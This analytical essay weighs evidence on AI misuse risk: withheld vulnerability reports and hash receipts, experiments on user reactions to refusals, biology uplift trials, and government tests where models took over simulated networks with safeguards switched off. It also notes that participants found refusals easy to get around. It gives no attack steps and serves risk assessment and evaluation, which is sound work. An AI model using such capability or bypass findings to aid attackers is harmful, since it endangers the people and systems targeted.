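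Three days earlier, the security expert Bruce Schneier had called the project a fantastic PR move. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI's review doesn't clearly contradict this, because the large improvement it found was in exploiting flaws. The evidence didn't establish Schneier's claim either. One of his readers pointed out that he couldn't know it was true without the data Anthropic was withholding.

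### Checking evidence that nobody can publish

Schneier's broader complaint was that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and this is the best reply to the argument about the filter. A company with no frightening results could also publish a few mild examples and claim to be withholding the rest. If a company would make this claim whether or not its model was dangerous, the claim is not evidence that the model is dangerous.

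Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Changing the document changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the document. Anthropic can publish the hash of a bug report now and the report itself after the developers have fixed the bug. Anyone can then check that Anthropic hasn't altered the report. The hash doesn't show that the bug is real, because a hash can be computed from any document.

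Claims about security flaws are best tested once the details are published. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says that security researchers usually wait 90 days after finding a flaw before publishing details, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. Nearly five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its published ledger. Anthropic said developers had fixed 421 flaws, but the ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a program's maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

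Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know how people use it. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that hired experts gave exactly the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. The maintainers' ratings suggest that this check was too generous. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, and still considers AI very useful for finding them.

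By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 629. The ledger had grown to 7,349 hashes. Outside security firms engaged by Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% valid. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers may never fix, and it excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review. Even so, the project has found many real flaws, and outsiders can now check some of them individually.

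This method won't work for pathogens, where the details may never be safe to release. Outside audits are more useful there, because auditors can see dangerous answers and publish a summary without the content. The UK government's AI Security Institute did this in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported that the model was a step up from earlier ones and significantly better at simulated attacks that required many steps.

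A summary can give readers enough detail to find a test's weaknesses without including instructions for the attack. In dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a programmer estimated that Mythos could take over the simulated company network for around $10,000, then listed limitations that the institute had disclosed. Nobody was defending the network, and the model lost no points for setting off alarms, so a real company might be harder to break into.

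An audit is informative because it could come out either way. Suppose auditors have an 80% chance of reporting serious danger if a model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Starting from 50%, a report of serious danger raises the probability that the model is dangerous to 89%, and a report of none lowers it to 18%. The second report is as reassuring as the drug recipe seemed before we accounted for the filter. But auditors need to be independent and to publish reassuring results as readily as alarming ones.

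Trials that substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones can provide similar evidence. Researchers let only some of the volunteers use a chatbot and publish how well each group does, so readers can judge how much the chatbot helps without seeing a dangerous answer.

### The cost of false alarms

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those credited on the GPT-2 announcement in 2019. A programmer who remembered that episode had some reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about Mythos seven years later.

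A warning can be sensible even if no harm follows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that releasing a model would cause $1 billion of damage, while delaying it would cost $10 million. The expected damage is $50 million, so the delay is worthwhile. But in 19 cases out of 20, the model would have done no damage and the delay would look foolish. With ten independent warnings of this kind, there is about a 60% chance that none of the models would have done any damage.

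A company that warns people only for publicity could have the same record. Listeners could more easily tell it from a sincere company if companies gave probabilities in advance. Ten false alarms would be unsurprising if a company had put the chance of harm at 5% each time, but they would badly damage its credibility if it had said 90%. OpenAI gave no probability for the misuse of GPT-2, and Anthropic said only that the consequences "could be severe" if models like Mythos spread.

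Successful precautions also make a warning look false. If developers fix a flaw before anyone attacks it, nobody can tell whether an attack would have happened. This is less of a problem for GPT-2, because five other groups had replicated the model and OpenAI eventually released it to everyone, so the lack of known misuse is fairly good evidence that it wasn't very dangerous. A year without known misuse after the release of Mythos would be weaker evidence, because defenders used a head start to fix flaws.

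## Experiments on refusals and risk messages

Someone who has seen dozens of silly refusals may think that people exaggerate the danger of chatbots, but they may have been sceptical already. The best way to find out whether refusals change people's minds is to randomly assign people to see different material and compare their reactions. Researchers have done this with refusals and with warnings about AI, but mostly in separate studies.

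### Five responses to the same request

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the United States put two questions to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 ratings. Every question looked innocent and came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might imagine being a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material to offend people with.

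The participant then saw one of five responses that a language model had written in advance:

- a flat refusal, with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declined but offered something related
- general information, which discussed the subject without any detail the user could act on
- a full answer

For some participants, the chatbots gave full answers when the motive was harmless and one of the other four responses when the motive was harmful. For the rest, this was reversed.

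Participants rated each response straight away on seven-point scales. Compared with a full answer, the other responses raised frustration by this many points:

| Response | All requests | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Redirection | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| General information | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Giving users general information raised their frustration and lowered their satisfaction about 60% less than a flat refusal did, so the wording of a refusal matters a lot to users.

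By itself, the imagined motive had almost no effect on most ratings. Zheng and colleagues report that participants with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one, but the last two columns of the table, which come from the same regression, show the opposite. The regression included a variable for whether the response suited the motive, but the response and the motive already determine this. It therefore can't separate the effects of the three variables, and its individual coefficients mean little. The sums of the coefficients for each combination of response and motive are meaningful, and they show that refusals caused less frustration when the motive was harmful.

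Participants also considered a flat refusal more ethically appropriate when the motive was harmful. Even then, they rated it about 1.7 points below a full answer. This result is less alarming than it sounds because all 20 questions were mild. For example, one imagined user wanted to know the benefits of a balanced diet in order to write a misleading advertisement, and refusing to answer would protect hardly anyone. Participants might have reacted very differently to a request for help with a dangerous virus. They were also role-playing, and the researchers couldn't check how well they stayed in role.

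The researchers designed the general-information response to seem cooperative without disclosing that it left anything out. Participants may not have noticed this drawback, and they rated the response about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reasons. Users might be much less happy if they found out that information was being withheld, as many were when they learned about Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5.

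### Refusals outside the laboratory

People also react badly to refusals when they choose their own requests. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, users see two models' responses to the same request and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons, using a language model to sort the responses:

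| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal because the model lacked the ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Users didn't seem to mind an ethical warning as long as they also got an answer. They judged ethical refusals more harshly than technical ones, perhaps because "I can't" is less insulting than "you shouldn't". But this wasn't an experiment, and the requests that led to ethical refusals probably differed from the others in many ways. For example, someone who asks for something forbidden presumably wants it, and will vote for whichever model provides it.

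Pasch also reports that users judged refusals less harshly when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content. Some users therefore seem to distinguish sensible refusals from silly ones.

Many newer models still refuse in the way that users dislike. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including some released in 2026. Most tended to justify a refusal by calling the request wrong or harmful rather than by citing their developer's rules. That may be fair when the request is harmful, but someone with an innocent reason for asking is likely to hear it as an accusation.

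A vote shows which response someone prefers, but not what they do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied this using logs of real conversations. Chatbot responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. Comparing such cases is almost as good as an experiment if no difference between the requests affects both the refusal and what the user does next.

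Thirteen combinations of a model and a group of users had enough data. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, there was no clear effect. A comparison that ignored differences between requests would have been badly misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the chatbot does. For example, users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could be chance, once Kireyev compared similar requests.

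These results are mostly about older models, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers. The penalty for a refusal also fell from about 17 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to about 10 for the January 2024 version. A refusal that drives a user away may still have worked as intended, for example if the user asked for malware.

Some users keep trying after a refusal. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of follow-up messages repeated the request or went further. Others may switch to another model. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes between models to estimate how refusals affect competition, and found that stricter refusals by proprietary models help weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. This supports the argument that refusals push some people towards open models, but it doesn't show how many of those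 people are dangerous.

Most heavy users could encounter a refusal even if refusals are rare. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on subjects such as religion and gun policy. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1. If each request carried an independent 1.2% chance of refusal, someone who made 100 requests would have a 70% chance of at least one refusal. Most people don't ask chatbots to repeat Wikipedia text, so their odds could be quite different.

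### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw no headlines. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI.

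The third experiment, with 4,800 people, repeated questions from the first two. These are the effects of the existential headlines, in points on each scale, compared with no headlines:

| Rating | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
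| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, though this was clear only in the first experiment. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was a fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of those harms. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the larger third experiment.

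This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers complacent about everyday harms. However, participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, while a government has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, similarly accepts the experiments as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but says they don't settle what happens to funding and regulation.

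The existential risk that Hoes and Gilardi had in mind is mainly that AI escapes human control. Their results may not apply to catastrophic misuse, which may be easier to imagine and involves a person who intends harm.

### An evening at Harvard

A whole evening on the subject might change more minds than five headlines, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

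*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Thirty-five changed their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster, and 29 of those raised it. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from broad bands and the median moved up by one band. The average rose by only about six percentage points.

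People who were new to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs and 3% lowered them. Estimates before the event were similar whatever people's familiarity with the subject, so the difference wasn't due to newcomers starting lower. They were probably hearing many of the arguments for the first time.

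Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin's counterarguments may have meant more to people who knew the field, but two people changing their minds is very little evidence.

There was no control group, so we can't tell how much the arguments themselves mattered. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour, even though the survey was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study. Field's reading test assigned texts at random and found no clear change in concern, but a short text is a much weaker treatment than an hour of discussion.

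### Which warnings make people act

People can believe a warning without wanting to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. Participants repeatedly saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

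Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction, the closest theme to catastrophic misuse in any of these experiments, ranked in the middle, ahead of inequality and mental health. Existential risk ranked last.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid messages about extinction because they don't like to think about death. But weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, so this can't be the whole explanation. People may find it easier to picture someone using a weapon than an AI system taking over. The researchers come from organisations that want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, which explains their interest in petitions. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Someone who finds a message about jobs more compelling may also consider extinction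 just as likely.

### Disliking a refusal and doubting the danger

None of these studies varied how trivial an example of misuse was and then measured belief in catastrophic risk, so they can't show whether seeing a chatbot give away a drug recipe makes people less worried about pathogens. The studies of refusals measured frustration, votes and whether users stayed, which are not opinions about danger.

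People can dislike a refusal without thinking that the alternative is better in every way. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some of its answers were true and some were false, and for most participants it also sometimes refused to answer. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Similarly, someone could be annoyed by every refusal they get and still think a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a virus. The large majority of Americans who told YouGov that AI tools shouldn't give instructions for making drugs presumably includes some people who have been annoyed by refusals.

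Participants also didn't think a system's answers were more accurate if it sometimes refused, so they apparently didn't take refusals as a sign of care. Explanations made refusals more acceptable only when refusals were rare. The system in this experiment refused because information was missing or conflicting, not because the answer might be harmful. But if people react similarly to safety refusals, frequent ones will do little to convince users that a company is being careful.

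Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of trivial examples directly. They could show each participant one of four conversations at random: a rude joke, a drug recipe with the details removed, a virologist's account of a chatbot rescuing a failed experiment, or a question about the weather. They would then ask how likely it is that someone will use a chatbot to kill more than 1,000 people in the next ten years, and separately how annoying a refusal would have been. If trivial examples reassure people, participants who saw the joke or the recipe should give lower estimates than those who saw the weather question.

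The experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers should recruit that many programmers and that many members of the public, because the same recipe could reassure one group and alarm the other. They could also tell half of each group that people who find truly dangerous answers usually don't publish them. If that raised the estimates of people who saw the recipe but not of those who saw the weather question, it would suggest that people don't normally allow for what they aren't shown.

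## Trials and records of how much chatbots help attackers

Programmers and safety researchers can have understandable reasons for their beliefs about chatbots and still be wrong. Which group is closer to the truth depends mostly on uplift, the help a chatbot adds to what the internet already provides. Researchers have tried to measure uplift since 2023, mainly for biology and hacking, with quite different results.

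### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers, usually novices, and randomly give some of them a chatbot as well as the internet, and the rest only the internet. Everyone attempts the same harmless tasks. Ideally, the people scoring the results don't know who had the chatbot. Researchers often express the result as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with a chatbot / success rate with only the internet

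A ratio of 1 means the chatbot made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the share of people who succeeded. Because people were randomly assigned to get the chatbot or not, the two groups should be about equally able. But in a small trial, one group can easily end up with more of the talented people.

The first trials were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, and neither found a significant benefit. Two laboratory studies from 2025 had eight and ten participants. With five people in each group, a gap at least as large as four successes against one would occur by chance about one time in five.

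### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they used isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The chatbot group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results.

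| Outcome | Chatbot and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells growing, participants with near-complete attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main outcome, the chatbot group's success rate was 0.79 times the comparison group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

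The secondary outcomes were more favourable to chatbots. The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. Its advantage was clearest in keeping cells growing, which it also achieved about six days sooner. The difference in success rate on that task was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but significant among those who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result by chance wouldn't be very surprising.

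They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher success rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who gets far into a task also counts as a success at every earlier step.

Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot would multiply a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 86% that chatbots help at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so its result deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it is probably the best single estimate available.

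The trial was too small to prove that chatbots don't help, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a chatbot and 40% with one, but both groups did far worse. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times the number who took part.

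The tasks were also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain anything illegally, and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, worked alone, and weren't allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker could take years and recruit a friend who had studied biology.

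A bigger limitation is the age of the models, which were about 16 months old by December 2026. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors notes that companies released four new leading models during the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, so nobody can run one for every new model. The author suggests running such trials about twice a year and using faster tests in between.

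### Biology on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result from a trial of biology tasks done on a computer, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight tests relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

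The overall figure of 4.16 may make the benefit sound larger than it was. It is probably a ratio of odds, not of scores, because Zhang and colleagues describe an improvement of about four times on one test as the most extreme case, and an average can't be larger than the most extreme case. If the novices without chatbots got 20% of the answers right, multiplying their odds by 4.16 would raise this to 51%, which would still be a large benefit, at about two and a half times as many right answers.

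Experts had taken four of the tests with the internet but no chatbot, and novices with chatbots beat them on three. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices may have had longer. Some participants also found questions from two of the eight tests posted online, though the researchers asked them not to look at the answers.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only 47 of the participants, who typically did one long programming task each. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did many shorter tasks, alternating between having a chatbot and not having one. This design is reasonable because it compares each person's results with and without a chatbot, but much of the evidence comes from only ten people.

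Despite existing safeguards, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm as well as for research. This supports technical users who say that refusals are easy to get around, but not those who say that the refused information isn't useful.

### Why the two trials disagree

The obvious explanation is that a chatbot can answer questions about lab work but can't do it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had chatbots lost some faith in them, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

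The scoring also made a benefit harder to detect in the laboratory. A participant who did almost everything right but made one mistake at the end counted as a failure on the main outcome. Questions on a computer give researchers many more results per person, and partial knowledge earns some credit. The ranges from the two trials, 0.74 to 2.62 in the laboratory and 2.63 to 6.87 on a computer, fall just short of overlapping, but they probably use different kinds of ratio and certainly describe different kinds of task.

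Another possibility is that novices don't know how to use chatbots well. In the computer trial, chatbots working alone often scored higher than novices using the same kinds of model, so some people must have ignored good advice or asked the wrong questions. In the laboratory, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the chatbots more didn't do noticeably better, so using them more may not be enough.

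The chatbots also gave a lot of bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They focused on a task that required participants to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, before starting the physical work. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 chatbot users who got that far had chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so lack of practical skill seemed to have stopped most of the others.

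But many of the 56 had requested several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. The effect of bad advice could be smaller than this difference, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

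Newer models give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A new trial could find more uplift if bad advice was an important reason for the poor results in 2025, but better models would make less difference if the main reason was participants' poor manual skills.

Biosecurity specialists disagree about how much attackers' lack of laboratory skill protects against biological misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that specialists shouldn't rely on it, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They and Rodriguez work with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also helped run the computer trial, so these three sources aren't fully independent. The laboratory trial gives their argument some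 support, since more than half of the novices without a chatbot kept cells growing, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

People with some training may gain more from a chatbot than novices do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that basic university-level biology would help users ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. Users with this training would also have less to learn in the laboratory. But they could already do more without a chatbot, so it might multiply their chance of success by less even if it added more danger. Suppose a chatbot raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.04% and a trained biologist's from 5% to 7%. The novice's uplift is fourfold and the biologist's is 1.4-fold, but the biologist's chance rises by about 67 times as many percentage points. There are many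 more novices, so the total risk also depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack.

The newest trial with a published result does little to settle this. In its November report, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection compared its model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. Novices used one of the two models to write a plan, and experts scored it. Nobody did any laboratory work, the sample was very small, and one participant's result was far out of line with the others. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift. A trial that small can't rule uplift out, and comparing two chatbots shows which is more helpful but not how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet.

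### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test than biology because a simulated network puts nobody in danger and a model can carry out the whole attack by itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore doesn't need volunteers. It connects a model to a simulated company network, gives it a goal and counts how often the model takes over the network. This measures the model's ability rather than uplift, but if a model can do the entire job, a novice who can start it gains most of that ability.

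The first such AISI network that a model completed, called "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, whose announcement had divided security experts, became the first model to complete it in April 2026. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a later test in which a newer version also took over a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model had taken over that system before.

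AISI had meanwhile been building something much harder. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to build with a security firm, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. Zero Energy had none, and it followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December:

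| Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The improvement between the two versions of Mythos could be chance, since each had only ten attempts, but chance can't explain the jump on Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded there 12 times in a row, which would have had less than about a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The head of the institute wrote that they had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

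The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might notice the intrusion and cut it off. (It might also not notice for months.)

Tests on real software and hardware suggest that AI models still could not successfully attack the best-protected targets in the autumn. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model completed any challenge in the hardest tier. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones, so the labels are probably only a rough guide to difficulty.

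OpenAI reports that in its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who needed one answer would have a 59% chance of getting it within ten tries, while one who needed ten different answers in a row would almost certainly fail. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky more closely, which makes repeated attempts harder.

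Safeguards matter less once an equally capable open-weight model is available. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability from Mythos and competing models. If the gap stays about the same, the test without safeguards will show how capable a model anyone with enough computing power could run within about half a year.

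Models' hacking ability has repeatedly grown faster than the people measuring it expected. AISI tracks the length of hacking task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. The revision from 8 to 4.7 months raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold.

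### What attackers have actually done

Tests only show what people could do with chatbots. The best records of actual misuse come from the developers, who can see their users' conversations. In June 2026, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* summarised Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking over the previous year. About two-thirds (560) had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware.

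Anthropic's September report also covers fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) links some of the cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. These cases show that people do try to use chatbots to cause harm, but there is no known case of anyone using one to kill people on a mass scale.

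The biology cases are the hardest to interpret, since the same research could have led to vaccines. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned accounts over the five cases it described. In Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, the company's head of threat intelligence says users don't announce that they intend to kill everybody, and the company says it erred on the side of caution.

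Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when few users are dangerous. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask a chatbot about biology wants to make a weapon, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. Of every 100,000 users, the filter flags about one dangerous person and 100 innocent ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false. The filter could still be worth having even if scientists who complain about being blocked are right about nearly every case they know of.

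Developers' reports of misuse cover a selected sample of cases. Anthropic warned, as the radio station WDBO reported, that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it had found. Cases chosen this way show that something can happen but not how often. They also leave out everyone the company failed to catch and everyone who used an open-weight model on their own computer. Better detection increases the number of known cases even if misuse stays the same.

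Malicious use accounted for over a quarter of the AI Incident Database reports that Gao and colleagues examined. Public databases have gaps too, because they depend on someone noticing the harm, recognising that AI was involved and reporting it. A fake video of a politician meets all three conditions, but a victim who loses their savings to a well-written email will probably never know whether a chatbot wrote it.

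Academic research adds little about real incidents. *The Role of AI Chatbots in Facilitating Online Harm* (Amidu) reviews 71 studies published since 2020, in which experiments were the most common method. The studies link chatbots to disinformation, privacy violations, cyberattacks and fraud, but an experiment in which researchers get a chatbot to write a scam doesn't show that anyone has lost money to such a scam.

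Records of ordinary misuse show that people use chatbots for hacking and fraud, but not how much of this crime would have happened without chatbots. A criminal who used a chatbot to write malware might otherwise have bought some.

### Four years without a catastrophe

The lack of a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared is only weak evidence that the risk is low, and it can barely distinguish the rates that specialists consider realistic. Their forecasts include annual chances of 0.3% and 1.5% for a human-caused catastrophe, depending on what they assume about AI. For a constant annual chance *p*, the probability of four years without one is

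(1 − *p*)⁴

The chance of four quiet years in a row is 98.8% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 94.1% if it is 1.5%. A quiet four years was therefore very likely in either case, even though the second risk is five times as large.

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 51.2%. It would take about 190 years without a catastrophe to make the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one. The record does count against much higher rates. If the annual chance had been 53% or more, the probability of four years without a catastrophe would have been less than 5%, but hardly anyone worried about misuse believes the chance was that high.

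If earlier models were too weak to help attackers much, only the past year counts, and someone who starts at 50% should move only to 50.3%.

Failed attempts would be more informative than catastrophes because they should be more common. Suppose there are 20 serious attempts for every catastrophe. The two catastrophe rates would then imply a 6% and a 30% chance of at least one attempt each year, and a 78% and a 24% chance of four years without any. If the police and developers could reliably detect attempts, four years without one would raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to about 76%. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish what they find, including how many suspicious cases turned out to be innocent. Nobody knows how many attempts the police and developers miss, and even the five biology cases might not be attempts.

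### Which beliefs fit the measurements

Technical users who in 2023 or 2024 dismissed the danger of chatbots helping novices make biological weapons were broadly right about the models they knew. The early trials found no clear benefit, and even in a mid-2025 trial, chatbots gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory. Most specialists had expected a larger effect in that trial. Many had seen chatbots outscore virologists on written tests and apparently assumed that more of this ability would carry over to laboratory work.

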